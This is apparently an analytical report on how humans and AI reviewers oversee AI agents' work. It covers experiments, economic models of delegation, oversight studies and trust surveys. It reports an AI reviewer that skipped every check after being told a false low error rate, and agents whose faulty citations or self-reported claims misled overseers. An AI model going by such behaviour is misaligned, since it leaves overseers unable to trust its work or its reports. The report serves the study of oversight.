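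When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. At 2%, it looked up nothing in about three in four reviews. At 5%, it looked up every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. It made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, so checking didn't increase gradually as the formula predicts. Partial checks would have helped, because a single lookup caught about a third of the errors.

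Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When he told it the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, 29 of the 40 reviews looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure (95% interval 10% to 35%). Using the times set in the instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per draft but caused a later loss of 135 minutes. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so wrong figures went out only when it hadn't looked up the lines that would have exposed them.

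A warning didn't help much. In another version, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

We can learn very little about people from these results. With a stated error rate of 3% and a break-even point of 4.5%, skipping the check was correct by the arithmetic in the instructions, and the reviewer mostly followed that arithmetic. People at work rarely know either number. They guess an agent's error rate from experience and may not know the consequences of a mistake. They also get bored or run out of time, and can miss a wrong figure even when they look at it. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of task, with errors that Lijo had planted. It does suggest that a company using AI reviewers should be careful about what it tells them about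 the drafter.

The unaltered drafts show how much the stakes change the number of audits needed. They came from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs are independent, its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. About 67 clean briefs would have been enough to stop reviewing at the 4.5% break-even point, but 140 is less than half the number needed at the 0.85% threshold.

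### When somebody else pays for the error

The formula so far assumes that the user bears the full loss from an escaped error, but often an employer or a customer bears it instead. If the analyst bears only a tenth of the 600 minutes, the analyst's threshold rises from 0.85% to 5/50, or 10%. An analyst using the 10% agent then has no reason of their own to check, even with a perfectly accurate view of the agent. Without checking, the total loss per draft rises from 18 minutes to 60, and the employer bears most of it.

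Huang and colleagues study this conflict in a broader model, in which the worker also decides whether to use the AI system at all. The worker chooses *d*, the probability of delegating a task, and *s*, the effort put into checking delegated work, both between 0 and 1. If the worker succeeds at the task with probability *p*ʷ, the AI system succeeds with probability *p*ᵃ, and a check with effort *s* catches a share *φ*(*s*) of the AI system's errors, the chance of a correct result is

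(1 − *d*)*p*ʷ + *d* *p*ᵃ + *d*(1 − *p*ᵃ)*φ*(*s*)*p*ʷ

The last part covers tasks where the worker catches the agent's error and redoes the task by hand, which succeeds only if the worker does it correctly. The worker and the employer each gain from a success, lose from a failure and dislike effort, but by different amounts.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure costs 6, while for the employer the amounts are 14 and 12. The employer bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. For a worker who is poor at spotting errors, and for whom doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1.5, these numbers give:

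| | Success rate | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 3.0 | 7.05 |
| Delegated and unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The worker delegates to gain 0.1, and the employer loses 2.15. The worker has made no mistake and already knows exactly how good the agent is, so showing them its real record would not change their decision.

The switch to delegation is abrupt because the worker's gain is proportional to the share of tasks delegated. If delegating one task in ten is worthwhile, delegating all ten is better. The break-even effort here is 1.4, so a worker who needs an effort of 1.5 to do the task delegates everything, while a slightly quicker colleague who needs 1.3 does everything by hand.

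Getting better at checking can cause the same kind of jump. The quicker colleague works by hand until their ability to spot errors passes a threshold, then delegates everything and puts in about half of the maximum checking effort. At that point the checks catch only about 18% of the AI system's errors, so the success rate drops from 75% to 70% and the value to the employer falls from 7.1 to 5.9. The employer gains from the switch only when this worker can catch about 36% of the errors. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is smoother, with checking effort growing from zero as the worker gets better at checking.

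A better AI system can also leave the employer worse off. Suppose the quicker colleague is poor at spotting errors. If the system's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, this colleague stops working by hand and delegates everything without checking. The value to the employer falls from 7.1 to 6.2 because the system is still worse than the worker it replaces.

Huang and colleagues look at several remedies. Paying workers more for correct results makes some of them go back to doing the task by hand, but the extra pay is wasted on those who were already doing so. Rewarding workers directly for checking makes more of them check, provided the employer can observe it. Rewarding time spent on the draft wouldn't be enough, because a worker can spend six minutes on it without checking anything.

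The change is abrupt partly because the model treats delegation simply. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster than the share of work delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work, and the change becomes gradual. A company whose employees have different break-even points would also see a gradual change overall, even if each employee switched abruptly. The conflict between worker and employer remains in all their variations, as expected, because the model gives the two different stakes.

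To show how real data could fit the model, Huang and colleagues use data from one clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI help. In 38 cases, the clinician was right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI system alone was right 36.8% of the time. The clinician took about a third less time with AI. The percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 correct cases, so the clinician's drop in accuracy with AI amounts to two cases. Huang and colleagues say the exercise illustrates the method and doesn't validate the model.

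### Whether checking becomes the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that can work with broad autonomy on many kinds of task. They argue that producing work is getting cheaper faster than checking it, so that people's capacity to check will limit how much useful work they get from AI. Two formulas carry the argument:

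cost of automating a task = difficulty / computing power

cost of checking it = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, from milliseconds for a programming error to years for an investment in a start-up. Companies automate a task when automating it costs less than a human wage, and they can afford to check it when checking costs less than they have budgeted for it. As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap to automate, while the cost of checking them stays the same. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use agents for tasks they can't afford to check, because a company keeps the gains while other people bear much of the harm.

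MIT Sloan, in an article about the paper, adds that systems now produce more code than anyone can realistically review and that the code often ships anyway, though it gives no figure. The unreviewed pull requests that Amplifying found fit this account, but they don't show whether reviewers were overwhelmed or thought the changes were safe.

The gap widens in the paper because the first formula includes computing power and the second doesn't. Catalini and colleagues assume these formulas and don't estimate them from data. If computing power also lowered the cost of checking, the gap wouldn't have to grow. An agent that links each figure to its source already lowers that cost. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools can do this and urge companies and governments to invest in them. It is still an open question which cost will fall faster, and it can't be settled with these formulas.

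The feedback delay is also a doubtful measure of the cost of checking. It suits a business strategy, which nobody can judge for years. But a wrong margin in the analyst's brief may do no harm for months, even though anyone with the filing can find it in five minutes. Catalini and colleagues reply that whoever approves the work stays liable during the delay, and they count this liability as part of the cost of checking. Lijo's formula separates the two. A more harmful error makes checking more worthwhile, while an error that is harder to find raises the threshold for checking.

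Catalini and colleagues also argue that agents will take over the routine work on which junior staff learn, leaving fewer experts and making checks more expensive. The second formula gives this result if wages are fixed. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they assume that experts' wages rise faster than their speed. Checking then costs more as experience grows, so this assumption, taken literally, implies that a loss of expertise would make checking cheaper. The prediction therefore depends on which assumption about wages is right.

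Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the system that does the work and the one that checks it may have the same blind spots. The experiments that Pan and colleagues cite support the warning, but Catalini and colleagues assume the size of the penalty for it in their model. Lijo's reviewer caught every error it looked for, but he had planted those errors himself, so the test couldn't reveal blind spots that the drafter and reviewer share.

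The size of the bottleneck also depends on the task. Catalini and colleagues distinguish work that is easy to check from work that isn't, and give mathematical proofs and protein structures as easy cases. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, though confirming a protein's structure can take laboratory work. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery with AI, finds that when checking a candidate takes much more effort than generating it, the number of checks people can do limits the rate of discovery. It also finds that the best division of effort between generating and checking depends on how well the system can rank its candidates before anyone checks them.

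For one person doing one kind of task, checking can become less of a bottleneck as the agent improves. Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week, spends 5 minutes instructing the agent for each brief, and then checks the brief for the time given by Lijo's formula. With the agent that is wrong 10% of the time, the analyst can finish about 130 briefs a week, compared with 27 by hand. A faster agent wouldn't raise that number if the analyst never has to wait for it. With an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, the number rises to about 410. Each brief is still as likely to contain an error that the check missed, so the number of wrong briefs sent out rises from about one a week to three or four.

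## How well people find an agent's mistakes

Lijo's formula gives the best length of time to spend on a check if the user knows how quickly they find errors. Few users know this, and someone can read a draft for twelve minutes without seeing the mistake. The surveys mostly asked whether people check, rather than whether their checks find mistakes.

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the result. Some kept prompting the AI system or approving its actions but checked only whether the final result worked.

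Other people check an agent's work, but they do it badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed silent defects but were still confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

### Detection and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a check works:

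detection rate = errors found / errors present

false alarm rate = correct results rejected / all correct results

A study needs to report both the share of errors that reviewers find and how often they reject correct work, because a reviewer who rejects everything finds every error, and one who accepts everything never raises a false alarm. A single accuracy figure can be high even if the reviewer finds no errors. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how often a user's verdict on an agent's work matches the correct verdict. If the agent is right 90% of the time, a user who approves everything unread would score 90% on this measure.

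In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off. If the overall rates held for an agent that got 10 of 100 drafts wrong, a reviewer would reject four or five of the wrong drafts and nine of the correct ones.

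These rates depend on how well a reviewer can tell wrong work from right, and also on how much doubt the reviewer needs before rejecting something. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to overseers of AI systems, has a measure for each. The standard formulas are

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

criterion *c* = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

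where *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A lower *c* means that the reviewer rejects work more readily. The video experts had a *d′* of about 1.1 and a *c* of about 0.7, so they were slow to reject. Someone with the same sensitivity and a *c* of zero would catch 71% of the errors but reject 29% of the correct ratings. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can therefore raise the detection rate without making them any better at recognising errors.

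Users can't measure their own detection rate, the share of errors they catch, because they don't know which errors they missed. Researchers have to plant errors or establish independently which results are wrong. Waiting for errors to occur naturally is impractical. Jarmak shows this with a workload in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 items contains about two defects, so missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points. If the sample contained 40 defects, one miss would change the rate by 2.5 points.

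For *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers put 36 errors into a paper that an agent had written and gave every reviewer the same copy. To measure false alarms, researchers need to show people correct work instead. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), some participants judged correct answers that they thought were AI-generated.

Detection rates are harder to interpret when the errors were not planted. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that a person working with a team of agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of some agents' errors in three experiments. The analysis includes only errors that somebody on the team noticed, so the true rates are probably lower.

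Studies use these terms differently, so it helps to check each study's definitions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, uses "false alarm" to mean accepting wrong advice, which counts as a missed error in this report.

### Three studies of people checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser while a person can watch and step in. The agent records its steps and reasons, with screenshots, in a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

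In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers ended up wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of those participants noticed this, and none of them worked out the right answer. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

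These failures measure the agent and the person together. The second study came closer to measuring detection, because participants judged answers that the agent had already produced, two-thirds of which were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising the trace:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, and participants found 39% of the wrong answers.
- A short text with links to screenshots raised this to 52%.
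- A specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and participants found 65%.

Each percentage comes from 23 judgements, so the best and worst summaries differ by only six wrong answers. Each summary also came with different tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier. Participants spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the specification, seven with the flowchart and five with the linked text.

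People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can make a wrong answer easy to accept, since an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price at one step.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one. The published averages imply these counts:

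| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when detecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't help people find more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. People found errors about 40 seconds faster, but the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. Across all answers, they were only 12 seconds faster on average.

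The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old interface, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, and that doubt gave them some reason to look again. With the new interface, they were equally confident in both cases. Each group of mistaken acceptances has only 11 cases, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The checklist's green ticks may be one cause. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

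The test may also have understated the interface's benefit, because participants could use the browser and many did the task themselves, which they said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life.

### Twenty professionals and one data-science task

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) tested whether expertise helps people find errors. They studied 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. The participants all used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and thought aloud as they worked.

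The task came from a real hiring assessment. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data doesn't record who left, so participants had to choose a substitute measure of leaving. Here the agent tended to make a serious mistake called label leakage. For example, it might define a "leaver" as anyone who sends few emails and attends few meetings, then predict leavers from their emails and meetings. The model may be more than 90% accurate at reproducing that definition, but this doesn't show that it can predict who will actually leave.

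Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed it. Of these 15 participants, seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts trained flawed models, so one more flawed model from an expert would have given the experts a higher rate than the novices. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, noticed or deliberately avoided the leakage.

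Four of the eight experts steered the agent's method themselves and reviewed its output critically, which no novice did. Their notebooks (documents containing code, results and commentary) were on average only 16% complete when time ran out. Across all 20 people, those who left more of the work to the agent tended to complete more of the task (the correlation between human involvement and completeness was −0.59) but understand less of what they had produced.

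Ma and colleagues also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity and the others scored 51%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The graders also left out items that didn't apply, and someone who never trained a model couldn't make the leakage mistake. Some careful participants may have avoided it only because they didn't get that far.

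Experts didn't always check the work carefully either. One expert handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. He explained that he doesn't verify thousands of lines of code. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding.

Participants then looked for planted flaws in another analysis, this time without AI. The analysis excluded people who hadn't adopted the software under study, and 70% of participants caught this flaw. The output also showed correlations of about −0.005, practically zero, but the text explained what a negative correlation would mean, and nobody caught that flaw. Finding it required comparing the text with the numbers, while readers could find the first flaw by thinking about the text.

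People also tended to overestimate their own involvement. On a five-level scale, seven of the 12 novices rated themselves as more hands-on than the researchers observed, and none rated themselves as less. The comparison isn't exact, because the novices rated their usual work rather than this unfamiliar task, but the result is another reason to doubt surveys in which people describe how carefully they check.

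The study had only 20 volunteers, all from one company, so it can show that experts sometimes miss a serious error but not how often they do. Ma and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses to test. The participants reported their own expertise. The time limit probably sharpened the trade-off between working carefully and finishing, since job applicants had several days for the same assessment.

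### Explanations people can check

In most experiments, explanations haven't helped reviewers find errors more quickly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer. It lists more than two dozen results from earlier studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In all five cases where the explanation made the answer checkable, the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. Only three of the other cases showed such a gain, and in those three, there was also a gain when people saw only the AI system's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations made the answer checkable, and they did so after the studies were done.

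Some explanations let people check an AI system's answer. If a system draws a path through a maze to show that an exit is reachable, anyone can see whether the path crosses a wall. A path that does is wrong, though another path to the same exit might exist. Highlighting the words that most influenced a system's verdict on a review, however, doesn't show whether the verdict is right.

The maze example comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In five studies with 731 people in total, a simulated AI system suggested which of four exits a maze led to, and was normally right 80% of the time. In the first study, some participants saw only the suggestion and others also saw the path. Seeing the path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions on small and medium mazes, but they accepted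 fewer on the largest, a 50 by 50 grid.

The researchers explain this as a choice about effort. A person can easily solve a small maze without help, so a drawn path saves little work. In a large maze, following the path takes much less effort than searching for the way out. Consistent with this explanation, later studies found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to use, such as a highlighted path instead of written directions ("left, up, right"), and when a correct answer earned them more money. Lijo's formula uses the same two factors, the time needed to find an error and the harm if it is missed.

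A maze is an unusually favourable case because the whole proof fits in one picture. The evidence is more mixed for the aids that agents offer in ordinary work.

**Sources.** A link to the right line of a filing should make a claim faster to check, but only if that line supports the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined the parts of several research agents for unfaithful statements and faulty citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the mistake rate was 3.8% for summaries of a single document and 62.0% for summaries that combined several. Research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) found that some people treat citations as a sign of accuracy, so a reader who sees a citation but doesn't open it may be worse off than with no citation.

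**Tests and diffs.** Running a test takes seconds, and a good one catches faults that a reader would miss. But tests the agent wrote may share the code's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. A diff shows the lines a change adds and removes, so the reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole program, but it helps less when the agent changes more than it needs to. One of Ma and colleagues' participants found it hard to understand code, let alone fix it, when the agent produced a lot at once, and preferred to work in steps. That makes sense, but it is one person's experience, and no experiment covered here compared how well people find mistakes in small and large diffs.

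Listing an agent's assumptions shows users choices that they can't see in the finished answer. The aquarium answer depended on whether the family lived in Washington state, and only two participants in the first Magentic-UI study realised that the agent had assumed they didn't. Participants in the later studies liked seeing assumptions listed, but the interface that listed them didn't raise the detection rate. A list can also falsely reassure people if it leaves out the assumption that matters.

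An agent can prompt the user to check its work by saying "I'm not sure." Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, studied such uncertainty cues in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that the cues motivate people to verify, and they report a better user experience. People who checked an answer by reading the agent's explanation reported lower trust and reliance than those who checked the sources, but found the process more seamless. If people chose how to check, their existing doubts may have affected the choice. None of these outcomes measures how many wrong answers people caught. Cues can direct users to wrong answers only if the agent is less sure when it is wrong, and the Princeton results showed that agents' stated confidence is a weak guide to whether they are wrong.

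### Attention when errors are rare

In the third Magentic-UI study, half the answers were wrong and participants knew their job was to judge them. At work, someone might review 20 drafts a day from an agent that gets 1% wrong. They would see about one wrong draft a week. If they caught half of those, they would find an error about once every two weeks.

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth investigated why sonar operators missed faint signs of submarines towards the end of a watch. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) traces research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a particular signal over a long period, back to his work. One explanation for these lapses is that vigilance uses up attention, and another is that watching a machine that needs little help is boring. Rest would help a tired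 reviewer, while more active work might help a bored one.

Reviewing an agent's work is only partly like watching sonar, because a reviewer can stop, go back and choose what to read next, while a missed sonar signal is gone. The two are more alike when an agent keeps interrupting to ask permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. A heavy workload can have a similar effect. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) reviewed research on automation and found that people with too much to do take longer to detect errors, and that some programmers skim AI-written code instead of evaluating it.

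Finding an error can make a user more careful again. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* had been careless until an AI system cited an article that didn't exist, and then started verifying again. A better agent makes fewer errors, so its users get fewer such reminders. A user who checks less because errors are rarer may be acting sensibly, as Lijo's model allows, but a tired user can also spend the same time on each draft and find fewer of its errors.

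Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. They base these recommendations on earlier research and don't test them. The Magentic-UI and data-science sessions lasted only one or two hours, so they can't show how people's ability to find mistakes changes over months of reviewing mostly correct work.

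### Whether a second AI can do the checking

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, and it can miss different errors than a person does. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) shows that if a person catches 80% of hazards, an AI system catches 60%, and their misses are independent, the two together miss 8% (0.2 × 0.4).

The share of errors that a person and an AI checker find together depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose the person finds 54% of errors, as in the third Magentic-UI study, and the checker finds 71%. If their misses are independent, together they find 87%. If the person finds only errors that the checker also finds, together they find 71%. A bad checker can reduce detection below the person's own rate. If it finds 30% of errors and the person stops looking because it has approved the work, detection falls from 54% to 30%.

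The figures of 71% and 30% come from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, including 22 of the 29 that the best system missed. The seven that no system found were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. People struggle with omissions too. A participant in the third Magentic-UI study said he could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

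Pooling checkers' flags also adds up their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. If five checkers each independently flag 10% of correct results, 41% of correct results will get at least one flag, and somebody has to check those flags. AI checkers may also raise more false alarms for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the work. *Beyond Accuracy* proposes that a longer trace makes an AI overseer more likely to reject correct work, partly because it contains more statements that the overseer can't verify.

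Asking an agent to check its own work is easier but gives less protection. Two of Ma and colleagues' participants tried it. One had agents critique each other, and the other asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both finished the whole task, but neither discovered the label leakage. The second participant asked only about completeness, so the agent could have truthfully answered yes even if the model was worthless.

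Using a model from another company doesn't remove the problem either. An agent running on a Claude model helped write the notebooks, and Ma and colleagues had an OpenAI model give them preliminary grades. Human experts corrected 15 of the OpenAI model's 160 scores, mostly on the model validity item, where it sometimes missed the leakage. The experts knew to look for that flaw because they had chosen the task to produce it.

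## How trust differs between users and whether it is justified

How carefully people check an AI's work depends partly on how many mistakes they expect to find, and their expectations vary with their job, their experience and the task. Two groups can trust AI to different degrees without either being wrong. To judge whether their trust is justified, we would need to know how often the AI was right for each group, which the surveys that report these differences don't measure.

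### Executives and employees

The widest gap appears in *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) from WalkMe, an SAP subsidiary that sells software for guiding employees through other software. The report covers 1,700 senior leaders and 2,050 office and hybrid workers in 14 countries, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Of the leaders, 61% trusted AI for complex work. Only 9% of the workers trusted it enough to use it for high-impact work, and 55% trusted it only for simple, non-critical tasks.

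A task's complexity is separate from its impact. Reorganizing an internal manual is complex but does little harm if it goes badly, while changing one customer's price is simple but can be expensive to get wrong. Fortune (2026) uses the phrase "complex, business-critical decisions" for both groups, which makes the two percentages look more comparable than they do in WalkMe's own report.

WalkMe makes a similarly lopsided comparison between the 88% of leaders who believe employees have adequate tools and the 21% of employees who "fully agree", so employees who merely agree count towards the gap. If the trust question used a similar scale, some of the 52-point gap comes from leaving out employees who partly trust AI. WalkMe also estimates that about a third of the workforce hasn't used AI tools. If the survey included those workers, the 9% would be about 13% of the workers who do use AI. These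 problems probably don't explain all 52 points, but the gap could be much smaller if both groups answered the same question.

Leaders' answers also vary widely with the question. Lichtenberg (2025) describes a survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes. Two companies that sell automation and cloud services sponsored the survey. *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (Semafor, 2026) reports that 66% of 2,700 decision-makers in a survey for the software company SAS said they trusted agentic AI, and about 75% trusted generative AI. The 60-point difference between the two surveys' figures for agents is larger than the gap WalkMe found between leaders and workers.

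A survey by TeamViewer, a software company, is better evidence that roles matter because it seems to have asked two groups the same question. ITPro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them* reports that more than six in ten executives would trust AI to make decisions without human oversight, compared with four in ten IT decision-makers. IT staff may have seen more failures, or they may expect to have to fix them.

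### Age, experience and expertise

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, part of Generation Z. Asked which work they would trust more, 69% of those with jobs chose work that someone did without AI, and 28% chose work that someone did with AI. Southern's *Gen Z Workers Pick Human-Only Output Over AI-Assisted* adds that 3% chose work done only by AI.

Gallup concludes that trust in AI-assisted work is far lower, but as Southern points out, the answers show a preference, not a level of trust. The same is true of the answers to First Page Sage's question about agents and search. Gallup's survey also can't show that young workers trust AI less than older ones, because it included nobody over 29.

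Southern says the gap is widening, since the figures for the same question were 65% and 32% a year earlier. The margin of error was 3.6 points for the whole 2026 sample and larger for employed respondents. If the 2025 survey was about as precise, a four-point change could easily be due to chance.

People who use AI more tend to like it more. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 62% of all respondents viewed AI at least somewhat positively, compared with 71% of daily users. In a smaller poll that Stack Overflow (2026) published in March, 47% of weekly users said that lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more. Gallup found that 44% of daily users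 were excited about AI, compared with 4% of people who never used it, but the figure for daily users had fallen 18 points in a year. That drop is a slight reason not to assume that use builds trust.

By contrast, greater expertise seems to go with lower trust in AI. JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers in 2026. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that 60% of developers with one or two years' experience considered AI's solutions slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years' experience.

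Beginners may trust an AI system more than veterans do without either group being wrong. If the system solves 80% of a set of problems, a beginner who solves 70% should rate it above their own work, and a veteran who solves 90% should rate it below, even if they agree exactly on how good the system is.

### The task and what depends on it

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people answered a question about how far they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work:

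- 48% trust it when they can easily verify it.
- 16% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions.
- Another 16% trust it for low-risk tasks only.
- 12% don't trust it for most tasks.
- 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

The most popular answer is mainly about whether the work is easy to check. A developer who runs a good test and then accepts the code is relying on the test more than on the agent. Stack Overflow describes this group as trusting AI for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", but low risk was a separate option, and some easily verified tasks can be very risky, such as a change to a payment system.

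Stack Overflow adds up the four favorable answers, reports that 87% have some level of trust, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The change in the question probably explains more of the increase than any change in opinion. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, the 2025 survey found that 33% trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43% in 2024. Someone who distrusted its accuracy in 2025 could hold the same opinion in 2026 and still say that they trust it when they can easily verify it. The respondents also aren't a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that they choose to take part and that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

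Developers' use of AI also varies by task. Stack Overflow reports that 67% use it to generate code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Developers can check familiar code faster, and a mistake in production does more harm because customers depend on those systems. Some employers may also forbid agents from touching production systems, in which case the 20% is a poor measure of how much developers trust AI.

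Sonar's survey, in which nearly everyone had some doubts about AI-generated code, shows a gentler decline in AI use as the stakes rise. *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, gives the shares of developers using AI as 88% for prototypes, 83% for non-critical internal software, 73% for customer-facing applications and 58% for mission-critical services. If these percentages include developers who never work on mission-critical services, the real decline is even smaller.

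### When both groups are right

An agent's success rate depends on what people ask it to do. An executive may mostly ask for summaries of reports, while an employee needs the agent to take an order from an email, look up the customer in one system and get approval in another. WalkMe found that workers use an average of 2.88 applications per task, and that half of those who use eight or more stop using AI partway through. If the agent gets 95% of the executive's summaries and 60% of the employee's orders right, high trust is justified for the executive and low trust for the employee.

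Someone who writes clear instructions may get better results from an agent than someone who doesn't, even on the same task. Their reports of how well the agent works for them could then differ even if both are accurate.

WalkMe has some evidence that executives are poorly informed. On average, they estimated that their organizations used 35 applications, while WalkMe's platform data put the average at 661. But the platform data came from just over 60 organizations, which may not be the ones where those executives work. An executive can also know how often an AI system's summaries are wrong without knowing how many applications the company uses.

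HRD's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust* cites a survey in which 76% of Americans said they can trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, while more than a quarter of employed adults use AI for projects at work. The article infers that a substantial part of the workforce relies on a tool it doesn't trust. That may be true, but the two percentages don't prove it, because the workers who use AI could come largely from the other 24%. It is also sensible to trust AI only some of the time if its information is only sometimes correct.

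### Attitudes, probabilities and behavior

Researchers can measure trust with an attitude scale, a stated probability or a record of behavior. The results can differ even for one person.

On an attitude scale, people rate how strongly they agree with a statement such as "I can depend on this agent", often from 1 to 7. This is quick, and it comes closest to measuring what Lee and See mean by trust. It can also show whether a group's attitude changes from year to year if the question stays the same. But a 6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any success rate, so nobody can tell whether it is too high. Attitudes to AI also combine different worries. In Gallup's survey, 48% of young workers said the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, and 15% said the opposite. Someone who sees AI as a risk might worry that it does their job badly or that it does it well enough to replace them.

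A stated probability is easier to judge. The researcher asks, "Of the next 100 briefs like this one, how many will have every figure right?" and compares the answer with the result of an audit. The difference shows how far off the user is and in which direction. The question has to specify the kind of task and what counts as right, because a user thinking only of typing errors will give a different number from one thinking of wrong margins. People also tend to give round numbers, which matters for good agents because saying 99% instead of 97% cuts the expected number of errors from three in 100 to one.

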